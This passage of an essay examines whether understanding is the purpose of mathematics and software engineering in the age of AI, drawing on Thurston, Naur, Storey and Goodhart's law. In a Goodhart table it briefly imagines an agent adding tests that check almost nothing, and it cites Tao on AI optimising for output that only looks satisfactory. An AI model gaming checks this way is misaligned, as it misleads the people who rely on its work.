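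Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and didn't sign either, is blunter about his own motives. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he grants that truth and beauty are visible from a distance, but says close up "you just want to win". He most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does. He has also written that many people enjoy mathematics mainly through solving problems, and may not want to continue if AI takes that away. In July he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students.

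Tsimerman is explaining why he does mathematics, which is different from what mathematics is for. A surgeon may love difficult operations, but the hospital employs her to make patients well. Similarly, while working on hard problems, Tsimerman and two colleagues developed a framework that helps other mathematicians find hidden algebraic structure in certain spaces. Peter Sarnak, who supervised his doctorate, calls him a theory builder as well as a problem solver. The competition he enjoys has produced a good deal of understanding, whether or not the competitors were seeking it. But if the people who work for the pleasure of winning give up, mathematics will lose the understanding they would have produced along the way.

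### Answers without understanding

Gowers and Tsimerman care about people having ideas, but Nguyen, the Google DeepMind researcher, is more willing to do without them. He shares the medallists' view of what makes mathematics valuable, but in his reply in Proofs and Prompts he also calls understanding relative, selective and "in some sense, a luxury". He calls it relative because standards change, as they did when mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and then to computer-assisted proofs. He calls it selective because experts routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and a luxury because the natural world is full of things we don't fully understand.

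Thurston would have accepted much of this. He lists seven ways of thinking about the derivative, the basic concept of calculus, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, and what you see when you magnify a graph. He then skips to a thirty-seventh, in the language of advanced geometry, to show that what is clear to one person can intimidate another. He also recalls learning as a graduate student that he could cite a theorem without reading its full proof. But understanding can still be an aim even though it varies from person to person, just as medicine still aims at health, which also varies. Relying on a proof you haven't read is also safer when somebody else understands it. When Thurston doubted a result, he could ask around until someone explained it, and that fails if nobody understands the proof.

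Nguyen is more convincing when he says that truth can be valuable without understanding, because mathematicians can use a statement as a premise once they know it is true. According to Quanta Magazine, by 2010 a group based in France had proved the André–Oort conjecture, which connects arithmetic with geometry, on the assumption that a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Knowing that the assumption was true would have completed their proof, even if nobody could say why it was true.

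Nguyen compares famous problems to the measurement of longitude, once a great scientific challenge with large rewards. Today anyone can find their position by satellite without any expertise, and nobody misses the challenge. The comparison works best when people already want the answer for some further purpose, as sailors did when they needed to know where they were. It works less well for the 10,000 primes, which the people who printed them turned out not to need.

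Part of Nguyen's argument appeals to Platonism, the belief that mathematical truths exist independently of us. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue, 2026) contrasts this with the view that people invent mathematics as they construct it. Nguyen suggests that if the truths already exist, we should welcome a machine that finds and confirms more of them. But Platonists can take either side of this dispute. Klainerman also believes that the mind discovers an independent mathematical reality, yet he thinks the creative core of the subject is finding concepts and seeing how truths connect.

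In *Applied mathematics has met the machine before*, Denys Dutykh (2026), who works on fluids and water waves, speaks for applied mathematicians, whose problems come from outside mathematics. He says that great conjectures give pure mathematicians direction and identity, whereas the identity of applied mathematicians is "attached to a service, not to a conjecture". They work on what their time needs, from the Manhattan Project to the climate, so an AI that solves one of their problems gives them something they wanted. Dutykh can also claim a long tradition, since according to Herodotus geometry began with Egyptian surveyors who had to remeasure the fields after each flood of the Nile. He adds that most applied mathematicians work under other titles, such as engineer, actuary or meteorologist. If they count as mathematicians, most mathematicians may not share the medallists' order of priorities.

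Dutykh does value understanding. He says applied mathematicians still prove that their numerical methods converge, meaning that their results approach the right answer as the calculation becomes finer. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) connects the two purposes. He calls it "only a half-truth" that abstract questions are interesting in their own right, because mathematics also draws its appeal from the ways of thinking it offers to science and engineering. If people in those fields stopped using mathematics to understand what they were doing, the subject would lose much of its legitimacy.

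On Avigad's account, then, understanding is part of what mathematics provides. Klainerman similarly claims that physicists and engineers use the concepts, equations and methods of mathematics but rarely concern themselves with the exact statements of theorems, much less their proofs. If he is right, a machine that only determined whether mathematical statements were true would be of limited use to them. But they don't always need an explanation. A meteorologist who wants a better forecast may be satisfied with a method that works reliably, even if nobody can explain why it does.

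### Whose understanding

An individual understands a proof if she has the abilities that Avigad describes. A community can understand a proof that none of its members could explain in full, as long as every part has someone who understands it and can teach it to the others. Nguyen mentions the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof takes up thousands of pages written over several decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

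Thurston thought that mathematical knowledge existed mainly in the minds and relationships of the people working on a topic, and that written documents only supported it. He went further in a 2010 online post, quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019): "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding".

Thurston's early career shows how far individual and collective understanding can diverge. As a graduate student he began studying foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and soon proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped going into it, although Thurston believed plenty of interesting questions remained.

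Thurston put much of the blame on his own papers, which recorded his conclusions but little of the background thinking that readers needed. He also realised that other people in the field had wanted to understand the subject personally and get credit for proving theorems, as well as to have answers. By the time he wrote his essay, he thought few mathematicians understood foliations nearly as well as specialists had at the subject's height. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to explain his thinking in notes, which he sent to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

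This is one man's recollection of one field, but the episode he describes closely resembles what the medallists fear, and it happened without AI. It was mild in one respect, because Thurston understood his theorems and people could ask him about them.

The medallists' argument depends mainly on collective understanding. Tao and the other signatories write that the companies' race to solve problems harms "the science of mathematics" and "the mathematical community", and Gowers suspects that most of them are concerned about shared understanding. A doctoral student who has a model prove her theorem loses something herself, but this does very little harm to mathematics if other people still understand the topic. The discipline is harmed when too few people can explain the results, teach them and see what to ask next. Many individual losses could eventually lead to such a shortage, since a community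 understands only what its members understand between them.

This reading makes the declaration easier to defend against Gowers and Tsimerman, because mathematicians can add to shared understanding whatever their motives. But it also makes the harm harder to establish. A community can absorb a machine's proof if enough people study it or if AI learns to explain it, and nobody knows how many experts a field can lose before its shared understanding fails.

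### One central aim

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that understanding is a central aim of mathematics. Nguyen concedes this while attacking the declaration, and Gowers, who counts himself among the problem-solvers, sees truth in both of his statements. Mathematicians' behaviour is better evidence than what they say. They keep looking for better proofs of established theorems, which would be hard to explain if they cared only about whether the theorems are true.

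There is much less support for the claim that understanding is the only aim, or that everything else in mathematics serves it. Thurston writes that "what we are producing is human understanding", but his evidence shows that people want understanding as well as answers, not that they want answers only for the sake of understanding. The French group that needed the generalised Riemann hypothesis had a good use for an answer without an explanation, and so do many engineers. With the word "primary", the medallists allow for other aims but rank them lower. Neither Thurston's argument nor the behaviour of mathematicians establishes that ranking for the whole profession.

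The first premise of the medallists' argument requires only that mathematics have a purpose distinct from the outputs people count, so it doesn't depend on that ranking. A count of theorems omits most of what Thurston, Tsimerman and Dutykh care about, and even Nguyen, who comes closest to valuing theorems for themselves, speaks of truths "that we find useful". But if understanding is only one of several central aims, a proof nobody understands may still have value, and mathematicians may not always need to explain one result before they let a machine prove the next.

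## What software engineering is for

Professional bodies broadly agree, in their definitions and codes of conduct, that the purpose of software engineering is to produce software that serves its users. The most serious challenge to that view came about forty years ago from a computer scientist who regarded the program as a by-product.

### The ordinary view

The IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2024) defines the field as "a systematic, disciplined, quantifiable approach to the development, operation, and maintenance of software". It distinguishes software engineering from computer science, which, like chemistry, aims to extend human knowledge. Engineers apply that knowledge to real-world problems, and must do so cost-effectively because resources are limited. On this division of labour, someone in computing who wants knowledge for its own sake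 belongs in computer science.

Users largely determine what counts as solving the problem. The guide formally defines a requirement first as a condition or capability that a user needs to solve a problem or achieve an objective. A defect is an observable difference between what people intend the software to do and what it does. If a bank requires that no account balance fall below zero, a single negative balance is a defect, even if the code is elegant.

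The 1999 *Code of Ethics* of the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery tells engineers to strive for "high quality, acceptable cost and a reasonable schedule". They should approve software only if they have good reason to believe that it is safe, meets its specifications, passes appropriate tests, and does not diminish privacy or quality of life or harm the environment. So an app that did everything its owner wanted could still fall short of the code by spying on its users.

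The Agile Manifesto, the founding statement of a popular approach that delivers software in short cycles, gives the highest priority to satisfying the customer with "valuable software". Another of its principles, which the University of Oxford's *Agile Principles* repeats, is that working software is "the primary measure of progress", and neither principle mentions the amount of code.

A program also has to keep working. According to the IEEE Computer Society's guide, development typically takes a few months to a few years, but people use the software for many years. Over 80% of maintenance goes into improving and adapting programs rather than fixing faults. The guide lists the "laws" of software evolution that Lehman and others formulated over two decades of research. The first is that people must continually adapt a program or it becomes less and less satisfactory. A program that assigns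 nurses to shifts may work perfectly today but become useless once the hospital opens a new ward or the law on working hours changes.

AI has led some computer scientists to take this view further. Sekharan and Thiruvathukal (2026), in *Now's the Time*, compare a conventional computer science degree to a civil engineering course in which students spend four years laying bricks and never design a bridge. They want graduates to design, verify and take responsibility for whole systems while AI does more of the routine coding. MacIntyre made the same distinction between architecture and bricklaying, and on this argument most coding counts as bricklaying. But Sekharan and Thiruvathukal still want students to practise reading and debugging code from the start, since people can't check or criticise a system they don't understand.

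### What users can and can't check

If the product is the goal, people outside the profession can judge whether programmers have reached it. A nurse doesn't need to know programming to notice that the scheduling software has left nobody on duty on Tuesday night. A theorem in pure mathematics usually has no users outside the field, and only other mathematicians can say whether its proof taught them anything.

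The users' check isn't perfect. Users may leave out something important when they describe what they need, or describe it in a way that programmers misread, and the guide names these as the two main problems with requirements in real projects. A program can then pass every test its developers wrote and still not do what users need. Users will often discover this fairly soon after they start using it. But they see only what the program does now, so they can't easily tell whether anyone will be able to change it next year.

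### Naur's theory of the program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) starts from the ability to change a program. He argues that programmers' primary aim is to build a theory of how the program deals with the problem at hand, and that the code and its documentation are secondary products.

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it, which is close to Avigad's account of understanding a proof. Knowing general principles is not enough. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't have Newton's theory of mechanics until she sees how the law applies to pendulums and planets and can recognise similar cases. Naur thought nobody could reduce this recognition to rules, any more than they could write down criteria for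 recognising a face or a tune.

A programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that its documents can't do for her. The hospital's scheduling program can serve as an example:

- *Relate the program to the world.* She can find the code that prevents a nurse from working a day shift straight after a night shift. She also knows which of the hospital's rules the program ignores, and why.
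- *Justify each part.* She can explain why the program fills the night shifts first. She may appeal to a design principle, but somebody had to judge that the principle suited this case.
- *Respond to new demands.* Suppose the hospital now wants every trainee to work alongside a supervisor. She notices that this resembles an existing rule that pairs temporary nurses with permanent ones, and she extends that rule instead of adding a separate mechanism.

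Naur argued that editing text is not the main cost of changing a program, so people shouldn't expect changes to be cheap just because text is easy to edit. Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the correct behaviour. Some fit the program's design, while others are patches that make the next change harder. Users can't tell the difference from the program's behaviour.

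### How a program dies

Naur supported this with two cases, which he had either experienced or heard about from people directly involved. In the first, group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group B had the full code with notes, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A.

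Group B was highly motivated, yet several of its main proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead used patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A's members saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

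The second case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for several years, starting during its design. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they hadn't understood the documentation properly and regularly ran into difficulties that the first group could easily clear up.

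Naur used such cases to develop an account of the life and death of programs. A program is alive as long as a team that has its theory controls all changes to it. It dies when that team breaks up, though it may go on producing useful results for years. This becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

To revive a program, a new team would have to rebuild its theory. Naur called this "strictly impossible" from documentation alone, since new programmers learn a theory by working closely with people who already have it, as they would learn a musical instrument. He conceded that a new team would usually have some knowledge of the old theory, but he still expected revival to be costly and thought the new theory might not match the old code. He recommended that in most cases the new team discard the code and solve the problem afresh, which would cost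 no more and possibly less.

Naur's two cases are good evidence that thorough documentation can fail capable readers, but they don't show that it must. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics suggests that group B's difficulty was knowing which parts of the material mattered. If a compiler has simple ways to add features, its developers ought to be able to document them so that a newcomer can find them. codepoetics also thinks that theory is spread across people, organisations, documents and the running program, so that a program transmits some of it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) contrasts Naur's position with literate programming, a tradition in which programmers write a program as an explanation for human readers. Its supporters hold that good prose is a highly effective way to convey a program's theory.

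"Strictly impossible" is therefore probably too strong. But a team can inherit a working program with all its documents and still be unable to change it well, and this weaker claim is enough to cast doubt on the ordinary view.

### Storey's three debts

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies Naur's idea to software that AI helps to write. Programmers have long used the term "technical debt" for the extra work that shortcuts in the code add to each later change. Storey, who studies software development at the University of Victoria in Canada, adds cognitive debt and intent debt.

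| Debt | Where it resides | What causes it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | Shortcuts in design and implementation | How the system can change |
| Cognitive | People | Shared understanding fades faster than the team renews it | How well the team can reason about changes |
| Intent | Documents, tests and other records | Nobody records the goals, constraints and reasons, or keeps them up to date | Whether the system still does what people meant it to do, and how well people and AI agents can develop it |

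Suppose the scheduling program never gives a nurse more than three night shifts in a row. If programmers have copied this rule into twelve places in the code, that is technical debt. If nobody on the team knows how it interacts with the rules for holidays, that is cognitive debt. If no document records whether the limit came from a union agreement or a programmer's guess, that is intent debt, and the team may be unable to find out once the people who knew have left.

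Storey saw the problem in an entrepreneurship course she taught, where student teams built software products over a semester and added features quickly. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when she talked to them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together.

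Storey describes only one team, which she taught, and she allows that its code may also have been messy. Her account can't show how much of the trouble came from each cause. But it illustrates Naur's point in an unexpected way. Under his definition, a program dies when its team breaks up, yet this one lost its theory while the whole team was still there.

She explains the loss by what programmers do when they write code themselves. Even a programmer who writes bad code has to form some idea of what it does, whereas one who accepts code from a model may not. Storey distinguishes between delegating a well-defined task to a tool, such as checking spelling, and "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt AI output with hardly any scrutiny. She cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that surrender raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong, so a team may not notice what it has lost.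 (Experiments on how well programmers understand code they wrote with AI test this mechanism more directly.)

AI may also reduce technical debt by reorganising messy code and writing tests. If so, a team's code could improve by every standard measure while its members understood it less and less. Storey says software development has never required any one person to understand a whole system. As with the classification of the finite simple groups, it is enough if people understand it between them. She recommends that teams treat shared understanding as something they have to deliver, alongside the code. For example, she suggests having an agent rebuild a feature in a different way so that the team can learn from it. This resembles Naur's advice to start afresh, which is much easier to follow when code takes little effort to produce.

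The technology consultancy Thoughtworks also raised this concern, placing it under "Caution" in its April 2026 survey of industry trends. Its *Codebase cognitive debt* (2026) warns that developers who understand a system less well are also worse at guiding AI, such as by steering agents away from bad design choices. In *The Intent Debt*, Osmani (2026) considers missing intent the one debt that agents can't resolve for a team. That seems right when the reason for a decision was never written down and can't be inferred from the code, though a newly hired programmer would have the same problem.

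### How much of the theory people need

In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts Naur's account but doubts that AI threatens it. He grants that programmers who use AI build less detailed mental models, but says that every mental model leaves something out. Before AI, a programmer might have understood every line of her own program but little about its libraries, the operating system or the instructions the processor carried out. AI therefore changes how much detail programmers omit, and losing some detail can't always be a disaster.

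As evidence, he describes his own routine of running two or three agents in parallel and comparing their results with his model of the system. He rejects about 80% of the results almost immediately, reviews the rest carefully, and turns about half of that into pull requests. He argues that if he had lost his theory, he would be accepting most of their output.

The point about detail is sound, but the older omissions were safer in one respect. A programmer who doesn't understand the operating system relies on others who understand and maintain it. If a team doesn't understand part of its own program, there may be nobody else to ask. Goedecke's routine also depends on a theory he already has, and a beginner would have much less to compare the agents' work with. His rejection rate will also stop being a good sign of understanding, because as agents improve, a programmer who understands the system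 very well should accept more of their work, and so will one who has stopped paying attention.

Another reply is that none of this is new, and that good engineering prevents it. Michael Würsch and others told Storey that clear specifications, rigorous reviews, extensive tests and documented designs should keep a team from losing its knowledge. The problem is certainly old, and the IEEE Computer Society's guide lists "limited understanding" among the main technical issues in maintenance. It also notes research suggesting that a significant part of maintenance effort goes into understanding the software. Storey agrees with her critics in principle but thinks the incentives have changed. When new code takes little effort to produce, a system can grow faster than people can absorb it, and even a disciplined team has to deliberately slow down. Both sides largely agree about what works, but these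 practices take time, which an estimate of what AI saves should take into account.

Some practitioners go further and say that programmers often don't need this understanding, since managers have always had to trust their teams without knowing the details. But managers can do that because someone on the team knows the details, so the comparison holds for AI only if agents can take over that role.

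Whether language models can have theories of programs is disputed. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues that they can't have theories in Ryle's sense, because people build theories by doing the work and models only absorb its written results. Dave considers a model's apparent explanation of a program an illusion. Goedecke points instead to the fact that agents make changes that work, and that in their logs they form, test and revise hypotheses about a system. When he races agents to find the cause of a bug, they sometimes win. He leaves open whether they can do this for every program, and expects more trouble with unusual ones.

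Dave's argument applies better to a model's training than to its later use. An agent that runs a program, finds that its guess was wrong and makes another guess is doing some of the work on that program. Naur's comparison with recognising faces also looks weaker today, because computers can now do this without anyone having written down the criteria. His claim about rules may be true and still not limit machines that learn from examples. If an agent could reliably explain, justify and change the scheduling program, the hospital would have no practical reason to care whether the agent had a theory or only something equivalent.

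A more practical weakness of agents is that they don't retain what they work out. Goedecke notes that they have to reconstruct their theory every time they start, so they are always in the position of Naur's new team with a dead program. He expects longer working memory, or some way for models to keep learning, to reduce the problem. Storey (2026) adds that agents can't easily take part in the informal conversations through which a team maintains its understanding. For example, a nurse's remark over lunch about why nobody uses the holiday screen may never reach them.

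### Understanding as a means, and programming as a craft

Naur called theory, meaning programmers' understanding of a program, the "primary" aim of programming. He argued that programs have to change and that only people with the theory can change them well. This doesn't show that understanding is what the field is ultimately for. If a program moves a hospital's old records into a new database and will never run again, his argument gives no reason to remember how it worked once it has moved them correctly.

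Storey's reasons are similar, since she mainly wants teams to understand a system so that they can change it safely. The programmer Geoffrey Litt says programmers should "understand to participate", meaning that they should understand the code well enough to keep contributing to the work they do with an agent. Willison (2026) reports the phrase with approval. These are all reasons to value understanding instrumentally. It can still be indispensable, as it was for the student team. But if agents could one day keep software working and adaptable without any person understanding it, most of Naur's and Storey's arguments would give users no reason to object.

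Programming can also produce understanding that is useful beyond the program. codepoetics describes programming as a way to find out what our practical goals should be by trying to automate them. A programmer who asks how the scheduling program should treat holidays may discover that two wards follow incompatible rules, which the hospital would want to know even if it cancelled the project. This understanding is also a means to something else, but the hospital might not gain it if a model supplied the finished program.

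Some programmers value the work itself. Goedecke, who uses agents every day, recalls that being a good software engineer in 2021 "felt great" and that he expected never to run out of the work he loved. MacIntyre would call this a good internal to a practice. Programmers also care about elegance, and codepoetics reports that vocal people in the industry accuse them of obsessing over it at the expense of commercial goals. These individual impressions don't show how many programmers would miss writing code by hand.

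Such programmers find little support in the professional definitions when a customer wants the program sooner. Their best argument for craft at work is that it leads to better software. codepoetics partly agrees, but distinguishes tidy code from a coherent overall design. Programmers can pursue tidy code for its own sake while the system as a whole remains badly designed, whereas a coherent design makes later changes simple. An employer has good reason to pay for the coherent design, whether people or AI write the code.

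## How optimising for output can work against a purpose

Mathematicians value their subject for many reasons, and until recently they seldom had to choose between them. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on Tao's lecture at the July congress, lists some of the goals of mathematical research: solving open problems, developing new theories and techniques, understanding the world, sustaining a community of mathematicians, training the next generation, adding to a shared body of knowledge, and creating works of lasting beauty.

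### Goals that used to rise together

Progress towards one of these goals has usually brought progress towards the others. A mathematician may have to invent a technique to solve a hard problem. Other researchers then use the technique, teach it and write textbooks about it, and someone may apply it in another field. Tao argues that because the goals were correlated, mathematicians could use one or two as proxies for the rest and rarely had to state the others. A department that wanted all seven could hire people who had solved hard problems and expect them to contribute a fair amount to the other goals.

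Premise 2 is that people rewarded outputs because these indicated that the work was serving its purpose. The essay's argument defends this premise better than the declaration, which Tao signed less than a month later. The declaration ranks understanding above problem-solving. The essay's argument requires only that the goals differ and that progress towards one used to accompany progress towards the others, so Gowers could accept it and still regard solving problems as an end in itself.

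Tao thinks that any measure may fail if people pursue it hard enough, but he gives two reasons why AI makes this especially likely. First, generative AI is what he calls "ungrounded", meaning that it optimises for output that looks satisfactory rather than for the property the output is supposed to indicate. This makes it unusually good at satisfying a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. Second, the AI industry has a financial incentive to produce achievements that it can demonstrate and quote, and mathematicians have used these same achievements as proxies.

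The technical reason applies well to a false proof in flawless prose, but less well to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean has checked. The remaining problem there is that a proof can be correct without people understanding it.

Tao's account doesn't explain why theorems earned most of the credit out of everything on his list. David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, offers an explanation in his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*. He describes an unwritten "honor code" under which definitions earn no credit, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems.

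Bessis compares a solved conjecture to a cryptographic proof, which lets someone show that they know a secret without anyone having to take their word for it. In mathematics, the secret was a new concept. People find it so hard to prove theorems that they could make progress only by patiently building better concepts, so solving a famous problem showed that a mathematician had found one. A hiring committee didn't have to judge the concept itself, which would have been much more a matter of taste. Bessis thinks this kept mathematics unusually healthy and left less room for nepotism.

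His own career illustrates this arrangement. In a paper he never submitted to a journal, he introduced definitions that he considers his most innovative work. He then used one of them to settle a classical conjecture, and that result permanently raised his standing. By his own account, he got the credit for the lesser achievement, but at least the credit went to the right person. If a machine can settle the conjecture without a new concept, settling it is no longer evidence that someone has introduced one.

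### Goodhart's law

Economists had met a similar problem in the 1970s, when central banks steered by monetary targets, such as the growth of the money supply, that had seemed to predict how the economy would behave. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a reliable statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) reprints the paper behind it. In a recollection that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he says he meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line". Oil prices and inflation had disturbed many economic relationships in those years, but he had noticed that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets.

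The more familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this version to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is an anthropological comment on the audit of British universities, so people were applying the law to academic work decades before AI could do such work. Both versions mean only that the measure will stop tracking the goal, not that the goal itself will suffer.

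*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples in the table are invented.

| Variant | How the link fails | In mathematics | In software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores owe something to luck as well as merit | The applicant with the most theorems also had the easiest topic | The programmer with the most merged changes also had the simplest tasks |
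| Extremal | The measure leaves the range in which people learned to trust it | Solutions come with ideas when people find a few a year, but not when agents find hundreds | Users benefit when releases go from yearly to monthly, but notice nothing when they go to fifty a day |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal | A funder who wants new ideas pays for machine-made proofs | A manager who wants reliable software has an agent add tests that check almost nothing |
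| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the measure | An author splits one result into three papers | A programmer who gets a bonus for each bug she fixes plants bugs to fix |

The regressional variant is the mildest, and it affects every imperfect measure. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as a score that equals the true goal plus random noise. A department that hires the applicant with the highest score selects partly for the noise, so it should expect the new colleague to be somewhat worse than the score suggests. It can correct for this by discounting high scores.

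Discounting doesn't help much with the extremal variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a proxy may work well under weak optimisation and then fail under strong optimisation, often with little or no warning. The planted bugs resemble an old story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell with some caution about whether it happened. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

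The medallists' complaint combines the extremal and causal variants. Mathematicians learned to trust famous solutions when only people produced them. AI may provide a second route to a solution, and it has vastly increased the number of attempts. When a solution may have come from either route, mathematicians have to find out which one produced it. If luck were the only problem, they could go on counting solutions and give slightly less credit for each.

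### When a failing measure harms the purpose

The following figures are also invented. In a year before AI, mathematicians solve 100 problems, and 90 of the solutions come from a new idea. In a later year, people and machines together solve 1,000, and 120 of the solutions come from a new idea.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Solutions that come from a new idea | 90 | 120 |
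| Share that come from a new idea | 90% | 12% |

The number of solutions has become a poor guide to the number of ideas. If nine in ten solutions still contained an idea, there would be 900 ideas in the later year, but there are only 120. That is a third more than in the earlier year, so a mathematician who cared only about ideas should prefer the later year, provided the extra solutions did no damage.

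Majka and El-Mhamdi call a similar outcome "benign". They write *G* for the goal, *M* for the measure and *ξ* for the discrepancy, so that *M* = *G* + *ξ*. To represent increasing optimisation, they keep only the cases where *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, then raise *m*. Among the remaining cases, they track the correlation between *M* and *G* and the average value of *G*.

Suppose that *G* and *ξ* both follow bell curves and that *G* varies more. As the threshold rises, the correlation shrinks towards zero, so the measure becomes of little use for distinguishing between top scorers. But the average of *G* keeps growing, so pursuing the measure still raises the goal. If the two are independent, with a variance of 3 for *G* and 1 for *ξ*, then at high thresholds the average of *G* is about three-quarters of the threshold.

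The result changes if the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. An extremely high score is then more likely to reflect a huge discrepancy than a great achievement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that these tails determine whether over-optimising is useless for the goal or harms it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful case in which the largest discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low, so selecting for the highest scores drives the expected goal towards zero.

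These theorems show that the same law allows very different outcomes, but they don't show which outcome mathematicians or programmers face. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that researchers still need to study how common heavy tails are in real applications. Their model also selects from cases that already exist, whereas AI adds new ones. Still, the model shows why premise 4, that strong optimisation breaks the link between output and purpose, doesn't establish harm by itself. In the invented example, mathematics would be harmed only if it also lost something worth more than the 30 ideas it gained.

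Solutions without ideas could crowd out those that contain them. Suppose mathematicians have time to study 100 solutions a year. Before AI, they study every solution and absorb 90 ideas. After AI, there are 1,000 solutions, and if they pick 100 at random, they should expect to absorb about 12 ideas, even though more ideas exist than ever. To do as well as before, they would need to pick 100 solutions of which 90 contained an idea. AI might help them choose, but attention is already scarce. According to Scientific American, journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet.

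A software team could have the same figures if 90 of 100 code changes used to help users and 120 of 1,000 do now. Its users would get more improvements than before. But while mathematicians can ignore an uninteresting proof, the 880 unhelpful changes become part of a program that people run, and programmers have to work around them whenever they change it.

Lost credit can also cause harm, and Bessis gives an example that had nothing to do with AI. He once thought of a theorem on the morning of a conference talk and announced it in a remark on his last slide, hoping that some young mathematician would write it up. He now thinks this was foolish, because claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to do the work.

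He believes that Math Inc, an AI start-up, has done this on a larger scale. The Mathlib community had spent years formalising Viazovska's work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which won her the Fields Medal in 2022. Math Inc joined the effort and used its insights, then went silent until it announced a complete formalisation of about 200,000 lines. The code was correct but lacked the structure others would need to build on it. Somebody could still make it useful, but Math Inc had already won the prestige of being first. Patrick Massot, an expert on formalised mathematics, advised young people to contribute to "less shiny projects" that companies were less likely to destroy.

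This is good evidence that the incentive to clean up was weak, though Bessis sides with the volunteers and doesn't show how many of them left. Mathematicians could reduce the problem themselves by giving more credit for cleaning up.

Harm could also come from lost training, if students stop working on problems that a machine has solved. The economist Joshua Gans doubts that they need to stop. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, points out that people can still work on a solved problem if the effort is so good for them. Gowers provides an example. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for any whole number *n* above 2, no two positive *n*th powers add up to another. He began with cubes, not knowing that Euler had dealt with them more than 200 years earlier. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between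 those, and so on:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

He found that *n*th powers always end in a constant row in this way, and that the constant is *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. He hadn't proved the theorem, but when he later studied the subject at school or university, he understood it much better for having found this himself. So he lost nothing by Euler having proved it first. But Gowers was 11 and "blissfully ignorant" of the proof, whereas a doctoral student has to know what has already been proved and needs a result that examiners will accept as new. Gans concedes that solving a problem removes the extra incentive to work on it, and that incentive may determine whether someone at the start of a career works on it at all.

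Harm of this kind can take a long time to appear. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells the history of German scientific forestry from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. In the eighteenth century, foresters began planting timber trees at regular intervals and clearing the undergrowth. Timber production and revenue rose, and their method became the world standard for a century. But the loss of leaf litter and plant diversity degraded the soil, disease and storms did more damage, and eventually the forests began to die. The consequences took several generations to become visible.

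The foresters harmed even the output they were measuring. The medallists don't claim that this will happen in mathematics, but it is conceivable. Tao notes that AI models learned from theories that mathematicians had built and rebuilt over centuries, and if fewer people did that work, later models might have less to learn from. But models don't depend on new human writing as much as trees depend on soil, because they can also learn from problems that a computer marks, which requires much less new writing. The forests show that a rising count can conceal damage for generations, but they give little reason to think that it usually does.

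### When people adopt the measure as their own aim

Under Goodhart's law, people still want the original goal, but the measure stops tracking it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different danger, value capture. A person starts with values that are rich and hard to put into words. An institution or a device then offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the person comes to reason with that version instead. His examples include a person who takes up exercise for her health and ends up caring about the step count on her fitness tracker, and an academic who comes to care about citation rates.

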